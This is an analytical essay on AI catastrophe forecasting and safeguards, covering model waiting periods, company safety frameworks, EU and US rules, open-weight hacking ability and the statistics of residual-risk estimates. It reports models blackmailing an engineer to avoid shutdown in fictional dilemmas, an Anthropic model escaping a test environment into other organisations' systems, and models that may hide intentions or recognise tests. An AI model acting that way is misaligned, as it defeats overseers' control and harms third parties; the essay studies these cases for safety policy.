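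Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the rule applies to each new model in turn, but they are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

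Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day rule would provide about a third of a year. That is similar to the time available under Greenblatt's Plan C, for which Greenblatt estimates a 20% takeover risk, and far less than the ten years in Plan A.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States would be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei does not explicitly say so.

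The number of days gained doesn't measure everything Anthropic's delay achieves. Better security could stop someone from stealing the model even if dangerous abilities arrived on almost the same date, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety. The waiting-period results don't measure such benefits either, but they suggest that short delays will not provide the years of research that the AI Futures Project considers necessary.

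### A small group of worried forecasters

One objection to these estimates is that they all come from a few people who were already worried about AI. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *AI 2040* together, so the 7% and the 15% are not independent estimates. Gould and Bostock work separately, but they used the AI Futures Project's model. Other forecasters see much less danger. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, even with rapid AI progress. That is lower than Kokotajlo's estimate for a world with a treaty, even though the panel was not told to assume one.

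One reply is that these forecasters have good records. thezvi notes that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, and that an earlier essay by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, closely resembles what has happened. These records are a good reason to take their views on the speed of AI progress seriously, especially as many other forecasters expected slower progress. The records are much weaker evidence about the chance of a takeover, since short-term accuracy did not correlate with views on long-term risk in the institute's 2022 tournament.

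A sceptic can also use this method. Someone who accepted the probability Greenblatt's table gives each plan, but thought every takeover risk in it was ten times too high, would get a total risk of about 3.8%, with 0.7% remaining under Plan A. Plan A, the best plan, would still remove the same share of the risk, but it might no longer be worth carrying out.

Some critics of *AI 2040* would reject the scenarios themselves. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole plan implausible and describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be almost all-powerful and people who don't. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the dispute is mainly about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but has no idea which side is right.

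Greenblatt's table has no row for a future in which superintelligence does not arrive for a long time, but a forecaster could add one. Suppose this future has a 50% chance and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the original table covers the other 50%. The total risk is then 0.5 × 38.15% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 20%. If Plan A were certain in the other 50%, the total would be 4%. The 50% and the 1% are invented, but someone as uncertain as Buterin needs estimates like them to decide how much a treaty is worth.

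The writer Ramez Naam argues that controls on computing could lead to authoritarian government. Greenblatt's 7% would not include that harm, because it counts only takeovers by AI. Kokotajlo replies that the plan is designed to prevent anyone from gaining that much power. Each country would regulate its own companies, several companies would have equally capable AI, and the public could see how they trained it. But he thinks full transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen, and without it the controls would be easier to abuse.

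Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology could accept this because they don't expect those events to happen. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since AI developers have already passed several points that people once regarded as obvious warnings.

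## How rules and safeguards have performed in practice

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D, depend on judgements about how well safeguards would work. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few AI safeguards, mostly on test scores and on harms far smaller than a takeover. The most useful experiments compare versions of the same model with and without the safeguard, because scores differ between models for many other reasons.

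### Removing hacking material from training

Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to weaken the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model on real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained with that data included solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

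Removing obvious security material from the training data lowered the score by about a tenth. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Without the removal, that extra training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the safeguard reduced that gain by about a sixth. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, and that part of the ability came from security content mixed into its general training data. That may be why removing the obvious material had a limited effect.

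The scores may understate the safeguard's effect because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, or by about a fifth. But a real attacker can usually try more than three times, which would shrink the difference in the share of tasks solved.

The effect on what attackers can do was probably smaller still, because they can choose a different model. Moonshot reported that an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Removing the data lowered the best score among the open models Moonshot reported by less than five points, from the 90.5% it would otherwise have been. Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It did not want an open model to push the limits of AI hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed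 models.

Maier praises Moonshot for publishing a comparison that few developers report, but points out that nobody outside the company can check an internal test's result. The test also measures an ability rather than damage, so a 10% fall in the score does not imply a 10% fall in successful attacks, let alone in the risk of a catastrophe.

### Training that passes one test

Anthropic has reported a much larger effect for a different kind of safeguard. In 2025 it found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three such dilemmas.

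| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| About three times as much of the same | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About zero |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test could remove about 95% of the measured misbehaviour, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Anthropic got a similar result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much data by training on advice conversations, which looked much less like the test. The model trained on these conversations also did best on an older version of the company's automated audit.

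Anthropic saw the same problem in a model it had released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models, which had not had that training. A risk estimate that assumed this training was 95% effective would have been badly wrong about Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in those situations.

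Training a model on cases similar to those in a safety test also makes the test less useful. Safe and unsafe models are then both likely to pass, so passing is little evidence of safety. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

Other methods generalized better. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents of this kind can change what a model learns from later training. Two models given the same later training adopted different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on before it.

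These are real improvements, and Anthropic says it has used similar methods in its newer models. But the experiments used older models and invented situations, and the audits that check whether good behaviour carries over are also tests. Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, still thinks alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic has also called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

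### What companies have promised

Most safeguards have no comparison as good as these, so outsiders have to judge them largely by what companies say they will do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit SaferAI, whose researchers also built the cyber risk model, assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published.

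They scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the framework didn't mention to 100% for one it met to the highest possible standard. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

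| | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

No company said what combination of probability and severity it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm could be before OpenAI would stop. None of the companies showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its limits, though Google DeepMind came closest, with some reasoning about how secure its models would need to be. No framework set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate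 for jailbreaks.

On reducing risks, companies scored lowest for protection against loss of control, with a median of 6%, and mostly described research they hoped to do. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. Murray and colleagues' cyber model has the same gap.

Some companies also tied their standards to those of their competitors. Anthropic's policy said that if another developer went ahead without equivalent protection, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind added a similar allowance to its framework. These allowances have some logic, since one company's caution achieves less if a rival has released something equally dangerous. But they also mean one careless developer could weaken several companies' safeguards at once, a kind of common-cause failure.

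A low score does not establish that a company is unsafe, because Stelling and colleagues scored written promises rather than what companies did or how well it worked. A cautious company with a vague document could therefore score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. The standard was also deliberately demanding. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models, so companies had no settled practice to copy. Some scores also involve a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

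Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI have since changed their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the May 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, but Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. xAI had earlier replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments without clearly explaining why.

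Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that only 12 of the 18 companies that had promised to publish a framework had done so. Publishing a framework is easy, but xAI broke a promise in its own when it released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on test results.

### The rules in December 2026

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into law.

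| Rule | Main requirement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks they pose | 3% of yearly sales |
| US federal framework | None; developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models | None |
| California's SB-53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
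| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's rules are the strongest of these. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation in California.

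Both the EU and California rely partly on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the Commission a framework that meets certain criteria. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can hardly break a framework that says only that it "may consider" pausing development, rather than promising to pause at a defined level of danger. Fines could therefore encourage companies to promise less, unless regulators set minimum standards.

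In September, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the United States had no mandatory national framework and that Congress was considering several bills, including a permanent ban on superintelligence. The White House's early-access scheme is voluntary, and the administration has refused to release information about it, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tests for or whether any developer has changed a model as a result.

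In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Scribner reports that Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the combined result is a licensing system in practice, although the order that created the voluntary scheme disclaims any licensing requirement. A government can therefore remove a model from the market without a new law, but how much this reduced the risk is unknown because nobody has published an estimate of the danger before and after the new safeguards.

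### The first test of enforcement

The EU soon faced a difficult case for its new powers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own model had got out of a test environment and into the systems of three other organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but its AI Office judged them insufficient and formally requested more information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

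On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said they could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not formally accused either company of breaking the law over these incidents.

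The AI Act may not apply to either incident. It exempts research, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both because they happened during testing. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report gives the opposite view, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. The outcome of this dispute could decide whether the Act covers internal testing, one of the most dangerous stages of development. If the lawyers are right, a company might have to assess the risk of a chatbot it sells to the public but not of a more capable agent it is still testing.

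Early enforcement has produced information that voluntary cooperation did not. When the first documents fell short, the regulator asked for more, and the companies replied. This suggests that the system can detect poor compliance, but it does not yet show that the companies have become safer.

### Open weights and use before release

The research exemption is one of several limits on what the rules cover. Companies may use a new model for their own research and coding long before they sell it. The American scheme gives the government at most 30 days' access before release, and by then the company could have been using the model internally for months. None of these rules required Anthropic to delay training its next model.

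California goes further by requiring frameworks to cover a company's internal use of its models. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify on that ground. The New York law will require companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, which could speed up the response to an accident but cannot prevent it.

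Open-weight models are harder still to regulate, because a government can fine the publisher but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. When British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models.

The US government forced Claude Mythos 5 and other models offline in June. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which showed similar hacking ability when the UK AI Security Institute had both models attack simulated computer networks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they did about equally well on three new networks, although neither completed the hardest one. The government's action may still have been useful, because it gave defenders some months to prepare, but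 it could not keep the ability out of attackers' hands for long.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest the gap has roughly held since then. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) gave a similar figure. The gap across all abilities seems to be shorter. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

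The risk can rise even if the gap between closed and open models stays constant. If closed models become able to do something dangerous in January and open models are six months behind, open models can do it in July, whatever safeguards the closed models have. Those safeguards delay the danger and give people time to fix software or strengthen other defences, but they remove it for good only if the defences are ready in time.

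Restricting open-weight models would also have drawbacks. AISI notes that people can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and use them for safety research. Moonshot argues that they help defenders who check old software for flaws. These plausible benefits are a reason to measure how much each open release adds to what attackers can already do, rather than treat every release as equally dangerous.

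### The case for more confidence

It is too early to dismiss the rules. The EU has had its new powers for four months, California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's has not yet taken effect. Regulators need time to hire staff, gather evidence and decide cases. Civil aviation became far safer over five decades, so an early assessment would have missed most of the improvement.

Companies have also responded to failures. Scribner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rewrote its safety rules and strengthened its monitoring. Companies scored low in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, but one that copied its competitors' best practices would score three times the current median.

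The training experiments are another reason for optimism. Anthropic found methods that improved behaviour in situations unlike the training data, and it discovered for itself that training on the test gave misleading results. If this progress continues, estimates based on today's safeguards could understate how well future safeguards will work. They could also overstate it, because future models may be better at recognising tests or hiding their intentions.

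The simplest argument for optimism is that AI has not caused a catastrophe. More than a billion people use it, and nothing has come close to killing 10% of humanity, the threshold in LEAP's expert forecasts. This is evidence against predictions of a disaster soon after chatbots became popular. If the risk had been 50% a year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe would have been about 6%.

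A clean record is much weaker evidence against smaller risks. The table shows how a clean four-year record should change the beliefs of someone who starts by assigning a probability of 50% each to the higher risk and to a risk of only 0.1% a year.

| Higher annual risk | Chance of four years without a catastrophe | Belief in the higher risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
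| 1% | 96% | 49% |

The record provides even less evidence about whether safeguards work. Suppose the risk without safeguards is 1% a year and safeguards halve it. Four years without a catastrophe would then be 98% likely with safeguards and 96% likely without them. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 in favour of the safeguards, which is almost no evidence either way. The record is also consistent with the risk having been close to zero even without safeguards.

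These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, but most of the four-year record comes from models much weaker than today's.

Smaller failures can provide evidence much faster. If regulators recorded how often agents get out of test environments and how long companies take to notice, they could see within a year or two whether a new safeguard had helped. Incident reports could supply some of these figures if the rules cover incidents in which nobody was hurt.

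## How much the result depends on assumed effectiveness

Nobody has measured how well any safeguard prevents an AI catastrophe, so anyone who calculates the remaining risk has to assume a value for effectiveness. A critic can object that the answer mostly restates the assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* partly supports this objection. It describes safeguards that work better in some settings than in others, that developers often apply inconsistently, and that have few shared measures of performance. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that once forecasters allow for the chance that their model is wrong, the forecast has to be a guess, because no model can estimate the probability of its own failure.

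How much the assumed effectiveness matters depends on the other inputs. With a 10% baseline, 80% coverage and 90% compliance, a safeguard that is 50% effective leaves a risk of 6.4%. One that is 90% effective leaves 3.5%, and a perfect one leaves 2.8%. Two people who agree on the other inputs could therefore reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 2.3 if one thinks the safeguard is perfect and the other thinks it is 50% effective. The table keeps the baseline and compliance fixed and varies the coverage.

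| Coverage | Risk left at 50% effectiveness | At 90% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The objection is strongest when a safeguard reaches almost everyone who could cause the harm. If coverage and compliance were both complete, 99% effectiveness would leave a risk of 0.1%, and 99.9% would leave 0.01%. The remaining risk would then depend entirely on a number nobody can measure that precisely. With 80% coverage and 90% compliance, the same change in effectiveness lowers the risk only from 2.87% to 2.81%.

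Risk falls most when an extra percentage point goes to whichever of coverage, compliance and effectiveness is lowest, because the formula multiplies the three together. When effectiveness is 50%, raising it by one point removes 0.072 points of risk, while raising coverage by one point removes 0.045. When effectiveness is 90%, the extra point of coverage removes more, at 0.081 points against 0.072. Someone who thinks current safeguards work badly therefore has more reason to improve them than to extend their use, and the reverse is true for someone who thinks they work well.

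The baseline usually matters more than coverage, compliance or effectiveness. In the 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried experts together, their final medians were 0.12% and 20% respectively. If those were baselines, a safeguard with 80% coverage, 90% compliance and 90% effectiveness would leave risks of 0.04% and 7%, so the second would still be more than 160 times the first. With the same coverage and compliance, going from a useless safeguard to a perfect one reduces the risk by a factor of only 3.6. A residual-risk estimate therefore probably depends more on its author's view of the danger than on their view of the safeguards.

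The ranking of two risks can be clear even when uncertainty about effectiveness makes their sizes hard to estimate. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) models two scenarios involving AI agents, one of them with a warehouse robot, and weakens one control at a time. Randomly varying the inputs widened the range of possible risks but did not change which scenario was riskier. This is only one comparison in one model, and a different assumption about effectiveness can still change which improvement looks best, as the coverage example shows.

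An input can sometimes be badly wrong without changing the result much. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk only slightly after learning that AI had helped novices in the laboratory far less than the forecasters expected. The forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by considerably more.

### Errors in the other direction

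The 3.5% figure should not be treated as precise, because it depends on the assumed effectiveness. But even perfect effectiveness would leave a risk of 2.8% in that example. Lowering a 10% baseline to one in a million would require coverage, compliance and effectiveness of about 99.9997% each. The remaining risk could also be tiny if the baseline were tiny, but showing that would take separate evidence about how dangerous AI is.

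The same uncertainty can also mean that the figure is too low. Suppose an analyst thinks effectiveness is equally likely to be 50%, 90% or 100%. The middle value gives a risk of 3.5%, but the average risk across all three is 4.2%, because effectiveness could be 40 points below the middle value but only 10 points above it.

Treating the baseline risk and the effectiveness of safeguards as unrelated can lead an analyst to underestimate the remaining risk. An AI system that hides its intentions is both more dangerous than one that doesn't and more likely to pass safety tests. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the baseline is 2% and safeguards are 90% effective; in the other, the baseline is 18% and they are 50% effective. Using the averages, 10% and 70%, gives a remaining risk of 3%. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives 4.6%.

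Bates points out in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that when several factors are each uncertain by orders of magnitude, a few extreme combinations can dominate the average. For example, if two independent factors are each equally likely to be 1% or 100%, their product averages about 25%, but it is 1% or less in three cases out of four. Bates is right that the average describes a typical case badly, but it is still the right figure for a decision. The spread shows how valuable it would be to find out which case is real before deciding.

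### Reductions for different harms

The biosecurity survey's medians imply that safeguards would remove about 68% of the risk, and Greenblatt's estimates imply that moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove about 84%. This difference is not evidence that an international agreement works better than DNA screening.

The starting points are different. Plan D already includes a small safety team. If the comparison began from Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, Plan A would remove 91% of the risk. The biosecurity figure also rises, to about 89%, if it counts only the risk that AI adds. Either set of safeguards can look better, depending on the starting points.

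The percentage reduction also depends on the period covered. The survey's figures are for a single year, in which the safeguards reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 68%. If those annual risks stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 72% without the safeguards and 33% with them. That is a reduction of 54%, even though the safeguards would be just as effective each year. Greenblatt's figures are for a takeover, which could happen only once, and they have no stated end date.

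The share of risk that a safeguard could remove differs even between closely related harms. A safeguard that removed all the risk AI adds would remove 85% of Righetti's total for epidemics started by lone attackers but only 76% of the survey's total, although AI adds a similar amount in both (0.85 and 0.95 percentage points). The survey covers a broader set of epidemics, so more of its risk exists without AI.

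In the Delphi study that Noetel reported, the panel estimated that each of the 24 risks would still have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under "pragmatic mitigations". Weapons and cyberattacks were at 12%, as was environmental harm. Even within this one panel, equal estimates could describe very different events, because the study's definition of catastrophe includes both mass deaths and large financial losses. One expert thought the concentration of power was especially persistent because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. A technical safeguard that works well against hackers might not reduce that risk at all.

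To compare two safeguards fairly, the same people would need to estimate their effects on the same harm, over the same period and from the same starting point.

### When rules are a sign of danger

Even a forecast that meets all those conditions may not measure the effect of a rule, because the risk in worlds where governments adopt strict rules is different from the risk if someone imposed those rules on the world as it is.

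In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord separates these two kinds of change with an example from climate science. Countries have lowered their expected carbon emissions, which reduced the risk. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a given amount of carbon, and extreme warming now looks less probable. This second change was evidence that the risk had never been as high as people feared. News that a government has passed a strict AI law can cause both kinds of change. The law may lower the risk, but its passage may also be evidence that the danger is serious.

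In the following invented example, strict rules always halve the risk. Governments are much more likely to adopt them if the danger is already visible.

| | Danger becomes visible | Danger does not become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments adopt strict rules | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the rules | 30% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the rules | 15% | 2% |

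In 10,000 hypothetical worlds that match the table, governments adopt the strict rules in 1,600 where the danger is visible and 800 where it is not. Catastrophe occurs in 240 of the first group and 16 of the second, so the risk given strict rules is 256 out of 2,400, or 10.7%. The other 7,600 worlds have 408 catastrophes, a risk of 5.4%. An accurate forecaster would therefore say that catastrophe is about twice as likely with the rules as without them, even though the rules halve the risk everywhere. The risk would be 4.6% if governments adopted the rules in all 10,000 worlds and 9.2% if they adopted them in none.

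The bias can also make a rule look more effective than it is. For example, if only unusually competent leaders would sign a treaty, some of the lower risk expected under it may come from their competence. The biosecurity survey avoids some of this bias because experts assumed the same dangerous AI ability with and without the safeguards, so they would infer much less about the danger from the passage of a screening law.

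Considering restrictions can also barely change a forecast of AI risk for reasons unrelated to whether the restrictions work. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters how the answers to various questions would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers then calculated how informative each question was, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%, while one about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%, almost 50 times as high.

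The low score may mean that the superforecasters thought restrictions would achieve little. They may instead have thought restrictions unlikely, which would also lower the score because the measure takes account of an event's probability. Or they may have expected restrictions to reduce the risk but also seen them as a sign of danger, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. The comparison included only eight people, so it is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

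### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

Economists and bloggers have argued about the same problem in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A conditional market cancels all bets unless a specified event happens, so its price is an estimate of the probability of an outcome given that event. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system called futarchy.

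In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, a market will correctly show that emissions are more likely to rise when countries sign it. A real market in 2022 gave an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the no-fly zone probably would raise the risk. But some of the gap could have come from what a declaration would reveal about how aggressive NATO's leaders were.

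In a later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight adds that letting the market make the decision does not fix this. Suppose people bet on two coins, and only the coin with the higher price gets tossed. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. The organisers reveal which way B lands a day before betting closes. An earlier bet on B is almost free of risk, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, nobody tosses it and everyone gets their money back. Traders will therefore pay more for B, although it is slightly less likely to land heads. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and traders did pay more for B.

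A forecast about an AI rule could go wrong in the same way. If a government will adopt a monitoring requirement only after a successful trial, a forecast that assumes adoption will look good even if most such requirements would fail.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but thinks they do so only when the people deciding use information that the market price does not reflect. He constructed an example in which the difference led a market to recommend keeping a chief executive whom the company should have dismissed, but found that such errors were rare when he varied the example. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to the coin experiment, Hanson agrees that the experiment's prices were badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after people set a price but before anyone decides. He would avoid this by announcing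 exactly when the decision will happen and letting insiders trade beforehand. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, each market could include "wait" as an option.

Hanson's conditions could hold when a company is about to choose between two projects, but they do not hold for forecasts of AI regulation made years in advance. Much will happen before a legislature votes, and officials may have seen confidential test results that forecasters have not. Dynomight's warning therefore applies almost in full to these forecasts, whichever of them is right about futarchy. Dynomight would still treat conditional markets as one piece of evidence, to be weighed sceptically like observational statistics.

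Randomisation is the most reliable fix. Dynomight suggests promising to decide a random one in 20 cases by coin toss and counting only the bets on those cases. Hanson proposes a less demanding version, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. No government will decide on a superintelligence treaty by coin toss, but a regulator could randomly choose which developers get an extra inspection, then compare how often agents escape from test environments at developers with and without one.

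Other designs help without randomising the policy. A market could count only if the vote is extremely close, since worlds where a bill narrowly passes should resemble those where it narrowly fails. Forecasters could predict outcomes well after a decision due next month. This stops the outcome from causing the decision, but it does not remove hidden causes of both. Forecasters could also give separate forecasts for each level of danger. In the invented example, comparing forecasts within each level (30% with 15%, or 4% with 2%) gives the right answer. Dynomight dislikes this method because it works only if people control for the right variables, and they can rarely be sure which those are.

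One advantage of a survey over a market is that it doesn't have to settle bets, so researchers can ask respondents what would happen if a government adopted a rule for reasons unrelated to the danger. But nobody can later check the answers against events.

### Counting the same rules twice

Many published forecasts are unconditional, so they already allow for whatever rules the forecaster expects. The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 project did not have to assume that governments would do nothing. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that his estimates allowed for substantial efforts to reduce the risks and would have been higher under business as usual. Subtracting the effect of regulation from such a forecast therefore counts some of that effect twice.

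Let q be the chance of rules that the forecaster had in mind, and s the share of the risk that those rules would remove. If the rules are not themselves a sign of danger, then:

risk without the rules = unconditional forecast / (1 − q × s)

The table applies this to an unconditional forecast of 10%. It uses the earlier figures of 80% coverage, 90% compliance and 90% effectiveness for the rules, which together remove about 65% of the risk.

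| Chance of the rules already in the forecast | Risk without the rules | Risk with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 14.8% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 28.4% | 10% |

Treating the 10% as a baseline gives 3.5% in every row, which is correct only if the forecaster thought the rules had no chance of being adopted. If the forecaster thought adoption was as likely as not, the correct figure is about 1.5 times as high, and if the forecaster was certain of adoption, almost three times as high.

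Comparing with the unconditional risk can also understate the effect of the rules. In the second row, the rules lower the risk by 9.6 percentage points, from 14.8% to 5.2%, but the difference between 5.2% and the unconditional 10% is only 4.8 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* makes clear that the 0.3% in the biosecurity survey is also an unconditional forecast. It could include some chance that AI would have dangerous abilities by 2028 and some chance of new safeguards. The chance of dangerous abilities was probably small, because the experts mostly expected them after 2030. Forecasters who answered today might include much more risk from AI, which would make their unconditional forecast a worse approximation of a world without that risk.

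Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact largely separately from how much a deflection mission would help, because asteroids do not respond to human policy. With AI, people create both the hazard and the safeguards, which makes the two much harder to separate.

### Safeguards that change behaviour

All these calculations assume that people behave the same way once a safeguard is in place. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that they do not. He concluded that the car safety rules the United States introduced in the 1960s had not reduced the overall death rate. Better-protected drivers seemed to have taken more risks, so fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, or risk compensation.

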